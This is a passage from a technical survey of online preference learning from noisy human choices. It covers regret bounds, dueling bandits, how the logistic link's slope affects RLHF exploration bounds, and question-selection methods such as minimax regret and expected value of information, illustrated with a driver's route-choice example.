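The gradient-descent proof does not assume that the person chooses well. However they choose, the total utility of their choices exceeds that of the offers by at most $2\sqrt T$. When the person errs, this difference is regret against their actual choices.

The logarithmic bound does need an adjustment, because the step from $q_t^2$ to $4q_t$ requires $q_t$ to be non-negative. If the person errs, $q_t$ can fall below zero, but by no more than the utility the person lost in that round. Hence $\sum|q_t|\le\sum q_t+2D_T$, where $D_T$ is the cumulative shortfall, and the inequality for the online Newton step becomes

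$$\sum_{t=1}^T q_t\;\le\;4\eta\Big(\sum_{t=1}^T q_t+2D_T\Big)+\frac{c\,d\ln T}{\eta}.$$

The more the person errs, the smaller the best step size. Choosing it well gives regret of order

$$d\log T+\sqrt{D_T\,d\log T}$$

against the person's own choices. The learner doesn't know $D_T$, so Sakaue and colleagues use MetaGrad, a method that runs about $\log T$ copies of the online Newton step with different step sizes and combines their estimates.

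Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, removes $T$ from this bound by adapting the cancelling idea of Gupta and colleagues. Each copy of the new algorithm has a parameter $\epsilon$ and regret of order $\sqrt d/\epsilon+\epsilon D_T$. Combining copies with different values of $\epsilon$ gives

$$\sqrt d+d^{1/4}\sqrt{D_T},$$

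again without knowing $D_T$. If the weights are known to be non-negative and to sum to 1, the order falls to $\log d+\sqrt{D_T\log d}$, where $d$ is at least 2.

None of these bounds limits the loss against the best available option, which also includes $D_T$ itself. Suppose the driver takes C three quarters of the time and B otherwise. B is worse by $0.2$, so the driver loses $0.05$ per round on average, and $D_T$ is about $0.05\,T$. For the second-order perceptron, the argument from coactive learning extends to this case and bounds regret against the driver's own choices by

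$$2L_T+\sqrt{L_T(1+4D_T)},\qquad L_T=d\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{4T}{d}\Big).$$

With two features, it gives these ceilings per round:

| Rounds | Against the driver's own choices | Against the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.074 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |

The middle column goes to zero, while the last column approaches $0.05$.

The learner may still do better than its guarantee. If it settles on C, it has no regret against the best option, and its regret against the driver's own choices is $-0.05$ per round. But the theorem must also hold for people whose errors don't average out. Suppose one driver has weights $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the menu is always A or a route with features $(0,\,0.8125)$, which is worth $0.65$ to them. They always take A out of habit and lose $0.05$ each time. A second driver, with weights $(0.8,\,0.6)$, also always takes A, which is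 the better route for them. The learner sees identical choices from both drivers. If it always offers A, the first driver loses $0.05$ per round, and if it always offers the other route, the second driver loses about $0.31$ per round.

Another measure of error adds up how much worse the person's choice is than the learner's recommendation, counting only the rounds where it is worse. If this total is at most $C$, Cai and colleagues bound the regret in the remaining rounds by order $d+C$. Their algorithm needs an upper limit on $C$ in advance because the total distance its estimate can travel is finite. Enough wrong choices could push the estimate so far that later correct choices can't bring it back, and the learner would then lose utility in every round forever. Gupta and colleagues state that their algorithm achieves order $\sqrt d+C$ without being given $C$, but they only outline the proof.

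### Choices that only beat the recommendation

Cai and colleagues' main proof also works if the person's choice is merely at least as good as the recommendation in every round. The bound of order $d$ and Gupta and colleagues' $\sqrt d$ bound then both apply to regret against what the person chose.

This guarantee can be weak. Suppose the driver never notices route C, takes B when the learner offers A, and accepts B when the learner offers it. Once the learner settles on B, its offers match the driver's choices, so it incurs no further regret against those choices and has nothing more to learn from them. The driver still loses $0.2$ per round compared with C. Coactive learning rules this out by requiring the person to achieve a share $\alpha$ of any possible improvement.

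Gollapudi and colleagues show what it costs to compete with the best option when the person only has to match the best option on a short list. With a list of $L\ge2$ options from a menu of up to $N$, their regret bound is of order

$$\frac{N}{L-1}\,d\log T.$$

To understand the extra factor, suppose the learner puts its recommendation first and fills the other $L-1$ places at random. The best option then appears on the list about once every $N/(L-1)$ rounds, and those are the only rounds in which the person is certain to choose an option as good as the best. For a menu of 20 routes and a list of three, the factor is 10. For a road network with millions of possible routes, the bound is useless, and Gollapudi and colleagues' lower bound for exponentially large menus shows that this isn't just a weakness of the proof.

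### Menus with special structure

On some kinds of menu, the number of mistakes is finite as well as the total regret.

Oki and Sakaue study M-convex menus, such as all the ways to choose a fixed number of items from a list. On these menus, an option is best exactly when no single swap improves it. Suppose a person can pack three of five items and takes the first, second and fourth. Each packed item must be worth at least as much to them as each item left behind, so one choice reveals six comparisons. To recommend well, the learner only needs to know the order of the $d$ weights the person places on the items, not their sizes. There are $d(d-1)/2$ pairs of weights, and a simple algorithm that records every revealed comparison learns at least one new comparison from each mistake, so it makes at most on the order of $d^2$ mistakes. A more careful algorithm reduces regret to order $d\log d$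 when losses are scaled so that each round's loss is at most a constant.

The same structure helps the learner detect errors. If the recorded comparisons imply that item 1 is worth more than item 2, item 2 more than item 3, and item 3 more than item 1, at least one choice must have been a mistake. Oki and Sakaue's algorithm then discards its records and starts again. With at most $C$ mistaken rounds, regret is of order $(C+1)\,d\log d$, and the algorithm doesn't need $C$ as an input. This version assumes that no two weights are equal.

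Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, covers menus described by whole numbers, such as how many units of each product to buy. The result requires that under some weight vector, not necessarily the person's own, the person's choice beats every serious alternative by at least a fixed margin on every menu. Such a margin always exists if the quantities are bounded whole numbers and the person never faces an exact tie. The online Newton step then makes only finitely many mistakes, and when the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, its regret is of order $d^2$ times a factor that depends on the range of the quantities. The corresponding bound for gradient descent grows exponentially with $d$ because it depends much more strongly on the size of the margin.

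### When answers are flipped at a constant rate

If a person errs at a constant rate, their cumulative shortfall can grow in proportion to $T$. In a related problem called contextual search, total error stays finite even with errors at a constant rate. The learner sees the features $x_t$ of a single item, guesses its value $\langle w^*,x_t\rangle$, and finds out only whether the guess was too high or too low. The loss in each round is the distance between the guess and the true value. A seller might use this to learn what a customer would pay for different configurations of a product.

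Suppose each answer is wrong with probability $p<1/2$, independently of everything else, and let $\kappa=1-2p$. Liu and colleagues proved in 2021 that the expected total error stays finite, but their bound grows like $d^{25}$ for fixed $\kappa$. The algorithm in Sakaue's small-loss paper runs in polynomial time, doesn't need to know $\kappa$, and has expected total error of order

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\kappa^2}.$$

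No algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case.

The bound follows from the same trade-off as the bound in $D_T$. Let $E$ be the expected total error. A correct answer moves the estimate in the right direction and a flipped one moves it in the wrong direction, so the net progress is $(1-p)E-pE=\kappa E$. The flipped answers contribute $pE$ to the shortfall, which enters the bound under a square root. Leaving out constants,

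$$\kappa E\;\le\;\sqrt d+d^{1/4}\sqrt{pE}.$$

The left side grows in proportion to $E$ and the right side only like $\sqrt E$, so $E$ can't exceed order $\sqrt d/\kappa^2$. The factor $1/\kappa^2$ is about 1.6 when 10 percent of answers are wrong, 6.3 when 30 percent are wrong, and 100 when 45 percent are wrong.

The assumption of a constant error rate fits preference learning poorly, because people usually find it harder to say whether a guess is too high or too low when it is nearly right. Under the Luce rule with $\lambda=10$, they are wrong about 12 percent of the time when the guess is off by $0.2$ and 45 percent of the time when it is off by $0.02$. As the learner improves, $\kappa$ approaches zero, so a bound that assumes a fixed $\kappa$ no longer applies.

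## How does the amount of randomness in pairwise choices change the regret?

Under the Luce rule, answers become less reliable as a learner's offers improve and the options get closer in utility. The theory of dueling bandits describes how this affects regret when the learner picks two options in each round and sees only which one the person chooses. Yue and Joachims introduced the problem in 2009 as a way to improve search engines while people use them.

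Early versions had a fixed list of options and learned about each pair separately, which is impractical for long lists. The contextual, linear version has a new menu in each round and a utility function that is linear in $d$ features. The person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$F\big(\lambda\,\langle w^*,\phi(y)-\phi(y')\rangle\big),\qquad F(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the product $\theta^*=\lambda w^*$ affects the choices, so algorithms estimate $\theta^*$. Below, scaled utility means $\lambda$ times utility, and regret is averaged over the two options offered unless stated otherwise.

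### One algorithm, step by step

In *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gopalan analyse an algorithm called Maximum-Informative-Pair. They assume each menu is drawn independently from the same distribution. The learner first compares random pairs until the comparisons cover every direction in feature space. The vector $\Delta_s$ is the features of the first option in round $s$ minus those of the second, and $o_s$ is 1 if the person picks the first option and 0 otherwise. Each later round $t$ has four steps.

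1. The learner finds the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta_t$, the weights that make the answers so far most probable. They solve $\sum_{s<t}\big(o_s-F(\langle\hat\theta_t,\Delta_s\rangle)\big)\Delta_s=0$.
2. It draws a confidence region around the estimate. With $V_t=\sum_{s<t}\Delta_s\Delta_s^\top$ and $\|v\|_V=\sqrt{v^\top Vv}$, the region contains all $\theta$ with $\|\theta-\hat\theta_t\|_{V_t}\le\rho$. This is an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions that the learner has tested often.
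3. It keeps the promising options. The estimated difference in scaled utility between two options is off by at most the margin $\rho\,\|\phi(y)-\phi(y')\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. An option is promising if, against every rival, its estimated advantage plus the margin is positive.
4. It offers the two promising options with the largest margin between them.

Suppose the learner has offered A with B and A with C a hundred times each. The margin is $0.1\rho$ for each of these pairs and $0.14\rho$ for B and C. If all three options are still promising, the learner offers B and C next.

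The radius must be large enough for the region to contain $\theta^*$ with probability $1-\delta'$. Saha and Gopalan use

$$\rho=\frac{1}{2s}\sqrt{\frac d2\ln\Big(1+\frac{2T}{d}\Big)+\ln\frac1{\delta'}},$$

where $s$ is the smallest slope of $F$ over the differences in scaled utility that can occur.

If the region does contain $\theta^*$, the best option is always promising. Any other promising option is worse by at most twice the margin between the two, since otherwise the learner would have ruled it out. The learner offers the pair with the largest margin of all, so the round's regret is at most twice that margin. The margins shrink as the comparisons accumulate, and $\|\Delta_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ adds up to at most about $\sqrt{2dT\ln T}$ over $T$ rounds. Multiplying by $2\rho$, which contains another $\sqrt d$, gives total regret of order

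$$\frac{d\sqrt T\,\ln T}{s}$$

in scaled utility. Dividing by $\lambda$ converts it to utility.

The bound's constants are large. With ten features, unit norms and $\lambda=1$, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about round 270,000, even if we leave out the initial random rounds.

### Why √T is unavoidable

Some preferences are too slight to detect in $T$ rounds, and a worst-case bound must allow for them. Detecting a utility difference of $\delta$ requires a number of comparisons proportional to $1/(\lambda\delta)^2$, so a learner with $T$ comparisons can miss differences of order $1/(\lambda\sqrt T)$. Losing that much in each of $T$ rounds gives a regret of order $\sqrt T/\lambda$.

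The dependence on $d$ varies with the menus. The $\sqrt{dT}$ lower bound of Bengs and colleagues applies when feature vectors have length at most 1, and it rises to order $d\sqrt T$ when each feature can range from $-1$ to $1$. Both bounds hold for more than $\max(d,16)$ rounds. For every algorithm, some choice of weights, menus and link function produces at least this much regret, though regret may be far lower for a particular person.

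*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) proves that regret can reach at least $d\sqrt T/(24\sqrt2)$ if the menus are large enough, even with feature vectors of length at most 1. In the construction, the best option depends on the sign of each of the $d$ weights, and getting one sign wrong adds about $0.24/\sqrt T$ to the regret per round. Maximum-Informative-Pair matches the $d\sqrt T$ order up to logarithms. For smaller menus, Saha and Gopalan have a second algorithm, with regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ for $K$ options. The two rates agree when $K$ is exponential in $d$, because $\log K$ is then proportional to $d$.

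### Random choices hide the order, consistent choices hide the size

Suppose two options differ by $\delta$ in utility. The learner offers them $n$ times and ranks first whichever one the person picks more often. The person picks the better one with probability $p=F(\lambda\delta)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the learner gets the order wrong with probability at most $\exp(-2n(p-\tfrac12)^2)$, so 95 percent confidence requires

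$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{2\,(p-\frac12)^2}.$$

For a difference of 0.1, this is about 2,400 comparisons at $\lambda=1$ and 28 at $\lambda=10$. Each comparison has a regret of 0.05, so ordering this pair adds about 120 to the total regret at $\lambda=1$ and 1.4 at $\lambda=10$.

Learning how much better one option is works differently. If the person picks the better option every time, the learner can tell that the difference is large, but not how large. Fisher information makes this precise. The variance of a good estimate from $n$ answers is roughly 1 divided by $n$ times the information in one answer. An answer about a difference of $\delta$ carries information

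$$\lambda^2\,F(\lambda\delta)\,\big(1-F(\lambda\delta)\big).$$

When two options differ in utility by 1, the Fisher information about that difference from each answer is 0.197 at $\lambda=1$ but only 0.0045 at $\lambda=10$. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 500 answers at $\lambda=1$ and 22,000 at $\lambda=10$. At $\lambda=10$, the person picks the worse option about once in 22,000 choices, and the frequency of those mistakes is the only evidence of how large the difference is.

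More consistent choices can be more informative. For a difference of $\delta=0.1$, the information rises from 0.25 at $\lambda=1$ to 19.7 at $\lambda=10$. It is greatest when $\lambda\delta$ is about 2.4, where the person picks the better option about 92 percent of the time.

The size of a difference matters when a learner uses answers about some pairs to rank others. Suppose the driver has $\lambda=10$ and the learner compares A and B only with a very poor route whose features are both zero. The driver picks the poor route over A about once in 400 choices and over B about once in 3,000. After 200 comparisons of each kind, the learner has more likely than not seen no mistakes, and it has little evidence that B is better than A. About ten direct comparisons of A and B would show which is better with 95 percent confidence.

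### The slope of the link function

The learner in this example observes how often the driver picks each option and has to convert these frequencies into differences in utility. If a frequency is off by a small amount $e$, the inferred difference in scaled utility is off by about $e/F'(z)$, where $z$ is the true difference. For the Luce rule,

$$\frac{1}{F'(z)}=e^{z}+2+e^{-z}.$$

The reciprocal of the logistic function's slope is 4 when the options are equally good and exceeds 22,028 when their scaled utilities differ by 10. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) uses the second case as an example, with utilities between $-5$ and $5$.

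The standard proof must cover every pair the learner might have offered, so it assumes the smallest slope for all of them. This assumption introduces the link-slope constant, $1/s$, into $\rho$ and the regret bound. Many papers write κ, some for the slope and others for its inverse. In units of utility, the bound is proportional to $1/(\lambda s)$. The next table gives this factor for utilities that differ by at most 1, along with the two effects of $\lambda$.

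| λ | Comparisons to order a difference of 0.1 | Information in one answer about a difference of 1 | Factor $1/(\lambda s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 240,000 | 0.0025 | 40 |
| 1 | 2,400 | 0.197 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 270 | 0.407 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 28 | 0.0045 | 2,203 |

From $\lambda=1$ to $\lambda=10$ the upper bound gets more than 400 times worse, even though the person chooses more consistently. The lower bound falls tenfold, because in the hardest cases all the options are nearly equal and more consistent choices help the learner. The large factor in the upper bound therefore comes from allowing for a learner that has used its rounds on comparisons with predictable outcomes, rather than from random choice itself.

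One response is to weight each comparison by its own slope instead of the worst one. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), which is mainly about corrupted answers, derives a confidence radius for a matrix weighted this way. The radius doesn't contain $1/s$ and grows only polynomially with the maximum length of $\theta^*$. But a comparison whose outcome is nearly certain then gets almost no weight, so the confidence region stays wide until the learner compares options that are closely matched.

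### Discarding poor options first

Kayal and colleagues build their Bayesian optimisation algorithm around close comparisons. Bayesian optimisation is the search for the maximum of an unknown function using few evaluations and a running estimate of uncertainty. Here, each evaluation compares two options from a catalogue that stays the same in every round. The utility function need not be linear, but it must have limited variation, as measured by a kernel function that the learner knows. The link function must be the logistic $F$.

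The algorithm works in batches, the first of about $\sqrt T$ rounds. With 10,000 rounds, the first three batches have 100, 1,000 and 3,163 rounds. Within a batch, the learner always offers the pair it is most uncertain about, and it doesn't use the answers until the batch ends. It then discards every option that, with high confidence, loses to some other option more than half the time. If the first batch is long enough, the person picks either option in any remaining pair with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so the inverse slope is at most 16/3 from then on. The first batch can include bad comparisons, but it adds at most about $\tfrac12\sqrt T$ to the regret.

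Kayal and colleagues use the older definition of regret, based on how much more than half the time the best option would beat each offered one. They show that, with high probability, the total is of order

$$\sqrt{\Gamma_T\,T}$$

up to logarithms, where $\Gamma_T$ measures how much $T$ comparisons can reveal about the utility function. For linear utilities $\Gamma_T$ is of order $d\log T$, so regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{dT}$. An earlier bound for the same problem was of order $\Gamma_T\sqrt T/s^2$.

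An option's loss in scaled utility is at most a fixed multiple of the excess probability, and that multiple is about 20 when scaled utilities differ by at most 10. This holds because the definition compares each offered option directly with the best one. If it instead compared both with a third, much worse option, a large difference in their utilities could produce almost no difference in probability.

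The guarantee's main weakness is that it requires a long enough first batch. Kayal and colleagues give a formula for the smallest $T$ that meets this condition, and this $T$ grows at least like $1/s^4$. For scaled utilities that differ by up to 10, it is more than $10^{19}$ rounds. The link-slope constant therefore no longer affects the regret's growth rate, but it still affects how many rounds are needed before the guarantee applies.

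In practice the method seems to work much sooner. Kayal and colleagues ran it on 275 restaurants from Yelp, with simulated comparisons based on the ratings of 20 users. Averaged over 60 runs, its regret was lower than that of an earlier algorithm without batches. Regret stayed high during the early batches and dropped sharply whenever the learner discarded options.

### Exponential bounds for language models

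Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. Researchers call a response's utility its reward and usually set $\lambda=1$, so the reward range $R_{\max}$ corresponds to $\lambda$ times the range of utility. Large ranges are realistic. If a question has one correct answer, nearly everyone prefers it to a wrong one, which implies a large difference in reward under the Luce rule.

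Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential growth of earlier bounds to the slope of $F$. The proofs of those bounds limit the error in predicted preferences, then divide by the slope to limit the error in rewards. The inverse slope at $R_{\max}$ is about $e^{R_{\max}}$, so the number of comparisons in the bound grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$.

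Chen and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of some methods, not only of the proofs. Several earlier methods compare a response from the model in training with one from the initial model. Once training has made some progress, the model in training nearly always wins, even if its responses are still far from the best. The initial model is then like the very poor route in the driver example.

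Their remedy is to train in about $R_{\max}$ stages, replacing the opponent between stages. The fixed opponent within each stage is called the sampler. The model learns to beat the sampler as often as possible, with a bonus for responses whose chance of winning is uncertain. If the sampler is far from the best, the model can reach a win rate well above one half, so its rewards are higher than the sampler's by at least a constant. The model then becomes the next sampler. Once the sampler is close enough to the model, a difference in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times the corresponding difference in win rate.

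The regret they bound in each stage is the difference between the best policy's win rate against the sampler and the model's, summed over $T$ comparisons. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt.) It grows like $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithms and a term for the penalty that keeps the model close to its initial state. They don't bound the loss in reward while training goes on. For the final model, they show that a loss below $\epsilon$ takes a number of comparisons of order

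$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7}{\epsilon^2},$$

again up to logarithms.

The new bound still grows quickly, as the seventh power of $R_{\max}$. If we ignore constants and take the exponential factor to be $e^{R_{\max}}$, the new bound is lower only when $R_{\max}$ exceeds about 21. At $R_{\max}=10$, the polynomial factor is ten million and the exponential one is 22,000. The theorem also requires the true reward function to be among a finite set of candidates, and the *probability* of each preference to be linear in $d$ known features. The Luce rule with linear rewards doesn't generally have this form, so $d$ may be much larger than the number of features that determine the reward. An appendix extends the result beyond linear probabilities, using a more general measure of complexity.

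The experiments provide only weak support for the theory. Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter language model for three rounds, using a reward model in place of people. On new prompts like those used in training, the trained model beat a baseline 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.0 and 72.4 percent for two earlier methods. The experiments did not vary the reward range. A separate comparison supports the argument about opponents more directly. Taking one of the two responses from the initial model lowered the win rate after the third round from 91.2 to 89.4 percent.

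### Exploring where past comparisons are thin

A bonus can also depend on which comparisons the learner has already made. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus proportional to $\|\psi\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, where $\psi$ is the difference in features between two responses and the features come from the language model's internal state. Maximum-Informative-Pair uses the same quantity to choose its pairs.

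Like Chen and colleagues, they bound regret in win rates against a sampler. They assume the Luce rule, rewards that are linear in the features, and a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. Part of their bound is of order $\sqrt T$ and doesn't depend on the features. The rest, the cost of exploration, is of order

$$e^{O(S)}\,d\sqrt T,$$

where $S$ is the maximum length of the reward weights. The exponential dependence on the scale of rewards therefore remains.

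Zhang and colleagues also state a bound for favourable data that replaces $d\sqrt T$ with $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ and adds a term independent of $T$. The quantity $\gamma$ measures how evenly the comparisons cover the feature space, and the expected squared component of $\psi$ must be at least $\gamma$ in every direction. Under their assumptions, this bound can't improve on the first, except perhaps in logarithmic factors, although they present it as an improvement. They require $\psi$ to have length at most 1, so its squared components in $d$ perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. Therefore $\gamma\le1/d$, which makes $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ at least $d\sqrt T$.

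The method did somewhat better in experiments than the theory suggests. Under the same training set-up as Chen and colleagues, it won 74.1 percent of comparisons on new prompts, against 73.2 percent for their method, each with a reported margin of about half a point. It solved 18.8 percent of medium-difficulty programming problems, compared with 15.0 percent. The feedback on those problems came from running the programs on test cases, so that result is not evidence about random human choices.

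### Logarithmic regret under a KL penalty

Training from human feedback usually penalises a policy $\pi$ for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, typically the model before this stage of training. With this penalty, the learner maximises $J(\pi)$, the expected utility of its responses minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The person with habits in Ortega and Stocker's model has the same kind of objective, and the solution is again $\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\exp(\eta\,u(y))$.

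Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the learner needs no exploration bonus under this objective. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from $\pi_0$. It then refits the rewards by maximum likelihood and adopts the policy that would be best if the estimated rewards were exact. Regret is $J$ for the best policy minus $J$ for the learner's policy, summed over rounds, and it grows only logarithmically in $T$.

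Two properties of the objective explain the result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy gives every response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under $\pi_0$, so samples from $\pi_0$ cover every response the best policy might give. The penalty also makes the objective smooth around its maximum, so a small error in the estimated rewards lowers $J$ in proportion to the square of the error. Squared errors shrink like $1/t$, and their sum grows like $\ln T$. Without the penalty, a small error can switch the learner to a different option, and the loss is proportional to the error. Errors shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, and their sum grows like $\sqrt T$.

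Wu and colleagues assume that the true reward function is one of a finite set of candidates. They extend the result to preferences that no reward function can represent, where they measure regret by how well a policy performs against its strongest opponent. In simulations with six options, regret was slightly higher than for methods with exploration bonuses but grew at about the same rate.

Rewards are assumed to lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the inverse slope of $F$ below 5.1 and avoids the problem of a large reward range. The bound still has an exponential factor, because it is proportional to $e^\eta$. The regret also leaves out the response from $\pi_0$, which is one of the two responses the person sees.

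The learner can have logarithmic regret here without its offers approaching the best option. When A, B and C are equally likely under $\pi_0$, the best regularised policy offers them in the same proportions as a person using the Luce rule with $\lambda=\eta$ would choose them. It therefore loses 0.17 in utility per round at $\eta=1$ and 0.03 at $\eta=10$, and KL-regularised regret counts both losses as zero. As $\eta$ rises from 1 to 10, $e^\eta$ rises from 2.7 to 22,000.

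We can turn the result into a bound on ordinary regret for the responses from the learner's policy. With $K$ options that are equally likely under $\pi_0$, the penalty accounts for a loss of at most $\ln K/\eta$ per round, so total regret against the best option is at most of order

$$\frac{T\ln K}{\eta}+e^\eta\ln T,$$

leaving out the factor for the complexity of the reward functions. Setting $\eta=\tfrac12\ln T$ keeps the second term near $\sqrt T$, but the first is then $2T\ln K/\ln T$. Average regret against the best option is guaranteed to fall only like $1/\ln T$, far more slowly than the $1/\sqrt T$ of the dueling bandit algorithms.

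## Which questions should the learner ask?

Someone configuring a computer may answer ten questions but not ten thousand. With so few answers, a bound on regret over a million rounds is little help, and the learner has to learn as much as it can from each question. Most methods for choosing questions therefore aim for a good recommendation at the end and ignore the quality of the options shown along the way.

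### If the person never errs

Suppose the learner knows that the driver's two weights are non-negative and form a vector of length 1, so the vector lies on an arc from 0 degrees (only the first feature matters) to 90 degrees (only the second does). As in the cutting-plane methods, each error-free answer removes part of the arc. A learner that can invent options freely can halve the remaining arc with each question, so ten answers leave less than a tenth of a degree.

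With only A, B and C to ask about, the possible cuts are at 45 degrees (A or B), about 27 degrees (A or C) and about 72 degrees (B or C). Cutting in half isn't necessarily best, because the learner needs a good recommendation, not a short arc. Minimax-regret elicitation, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed, works directly on the recommendation. If $W$ is the set of weights that fit the answers so far, the max regret of recommending option $y$ is

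$$\mathrm{MR}(y)=\max_{w\in W}\;\max_{y'}\;\langle w,\phi(y')-\phi(y)\rangle.$$

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes max regret as the loss when an adversary picks the person's utility function. The learner recommends the option with the lowest max regret. Before any questions, A and B each have a max regret of 1. C has a max regret of 0.4, the loss to a driver who cares only about the first feature and gets C instead of A.

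*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) presents the current solution strategy, a rule for choosing the next question. The rule uses only the current recommendation (here C) and the option the adversary would put in its place (here A), and picks the question that could most reduce the regret between them. If the learner asks "C or A?" and the driver picks A, then A is certainly the best option. If the driver picks C, the max regret of C falls to 0.2. The question that halves the arc, "A or B?", is worse because it leaves a max regret of 0.28 if the driver picks A and 0.2 if they pick B.

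The driver in the example picks C over A. The learner then asks about B, the remaining rival, and the driver picks C again. The max regret of C is now zero, which proves that C is best even though 45 degrees of possible weights remain. Learners often stop earlier, once the lowest max regret drops below a tolerance, as in *RIGA* (2023).

The current strategy for choosing questions is a heuristic, and planning them optimally is much harder. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) studies a learner that fixes its questions in advance to minimise worst-case regret. Even with two options to recommend, evaluating a set of questions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large instance.

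### How one wrong answer discards the true weights

At $\lambda=10$, the driver picks A over C by mistake about 2 percent of the time. When that happens, the learner keeps only the weights below 27 degrees, which rules out the true weights at 53 degrees. It calculates a max regret of zero for A, recommends A and stops. The driver loses 0.4, and no later answer can correct the mistake.

The risk grows with the number of questions. If each answer is wrong 5 percent of the time, the true weights remain in the set after twenty questions only 36 percent of the time. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, raise this objection to methods that progressively shrink the set of possible weights. They replace the set with a probability distribution. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every weight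 vector by the chance that a person with those weights would give that answer. A wrong answer can lower the probability of the true weights, but later answers can raise it again.

Their learner compares two options by the expected regret of choosing $y$ over $y'$, which averages $\max\{0,\,u(y')-u(y)\}$ over the distribution. It recommends the option whose largest expected regret against any alternative is smallest, then asks the person to compare that option with the alternative that gives the largest regret. It stops when this regret falls below a chosen share of its initial value. They compute these regrets by integer programming, so the method can handle problems with about $2^{99}$ feasible solutions. Because the method allows for errors in the answers, a low expected regret is no longer a guarantee, since it depends on the initial distribution and on their assumption of normally distributed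 noise.

### What is an answer worth?

Another Bayesian criterion measures how much an answer improves the recommendation. The expected value of information of a question, or EVOI, is the expected utility of the best recommendation after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best recommendation now. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) writes the first part as

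$$\mathrm{PEU}(Q)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid Q)\,\max_y\,\mathbb E\big[u(y)\mid r\big],$$

where $r$ runs over the possible answers to question $Q$.

Suppose the learner thinks the driver has one of three weight vectors:

| Weights | Probability | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0)$ | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $(0.6,\,0.8)$ | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| $(0,\,1)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

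Without asking anything, the learner recommends C, which has an expected utility of 0.85. Suppose it asks "A or C?" and the driver never errs. Only the first kind of driver picks A, and the learner then recommends A, which has a utility of 1. Otherwise it recommends C, which has an average utility of 0.933 for the other two kinds. The expected utility with the question is $0.25\cdot1+0.75\cdot0.933=0.95$, so the EVOI is 0.10. The EVOI of "A or B?" is also 0.10, while that of "B or C?" is only 0.05.

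Errors in the driver's answers reduce these values. If the driver follows the Luce rule with $\lambda=10$, "A or C?" has an EVOI of 0.094, "A or B?" 0.076 and "B or C?" 0.032. At $\lambda=1$ all three have an EVOI of zero, because the learner would recommend C whatever the answer to any one question. If the driver chose A over C three times in a row, the learner would recommend A instead, but a learner that stops when no question has a positive EVOI would never ask the first time.

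*Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) describes the same weakness in a recommender that asks for ratings, where two questions may be valuable together but worthless separately. Planning several questions ahead avoids this weakness in principle. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) notes that the best plan is very hard to compute, so its method looks only one question ahead.

### Ask about the options you would recommend

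Even if the learner looks only one step ahead, a large catalogue has far too many pairs to check. Viappiani and Boutilier proved in 2010 that the learner can solve an easier problem instead, because the best set of options to recommend is also a best set to ask about. The best set to recommend has the highest expected utility of selection, which is the expected utility of what the person takes if they pick the option they like best from the set. For the three possible drivers, this is 0.95 for A and C, and 0.90 for each of the other pairs.

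For a person who doesn't err, the proof has two steps.

1. After asking about a set, the learner can always recommend the option the person picked. Asking about a set is therefore worth at least as much as recommending it.
2. Take any question and collect the options the learner would recommend after each possible answer. For "A or B?", these are A and C. A person choosing freely from this new set does at least as well as a person who gets the option the learner assigns. Recommending the new set is therefore worth at least as much as asking the original question.

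Asking about the best recommendation set is worth at least as much as recommending it (first step), and no question is worth more than recommending that set (second step).

How well the result holds when the person makes errors depends on the response model. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) notes that the best recommendation set is also the best query set under several natural response models. For example, the proof still works for pairs if the person picks the better option with the same probability, at least one half, in every pair, and the expected utility of selection accounts for those errors.

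Under the Luce rule the second step can fail, because the person may pick badly from the new set, but the loss is limited. When two options differ by $\delta$, the average loss from the person's errors is $\delta/(1+e^{\lambda\delta})$, which never exceeds $0.28/\lambda$. A learner that asks about the pair that would be best to recommend to an error-free person is therefore within $0.28/\lambda$ of the best possible question. This bound is 0.028 at $\lambda=10$ and 0.28 at $\lambda=1$, where it exceeds the 0.15 that would be gained from perfect knowledge of the driver in this example.

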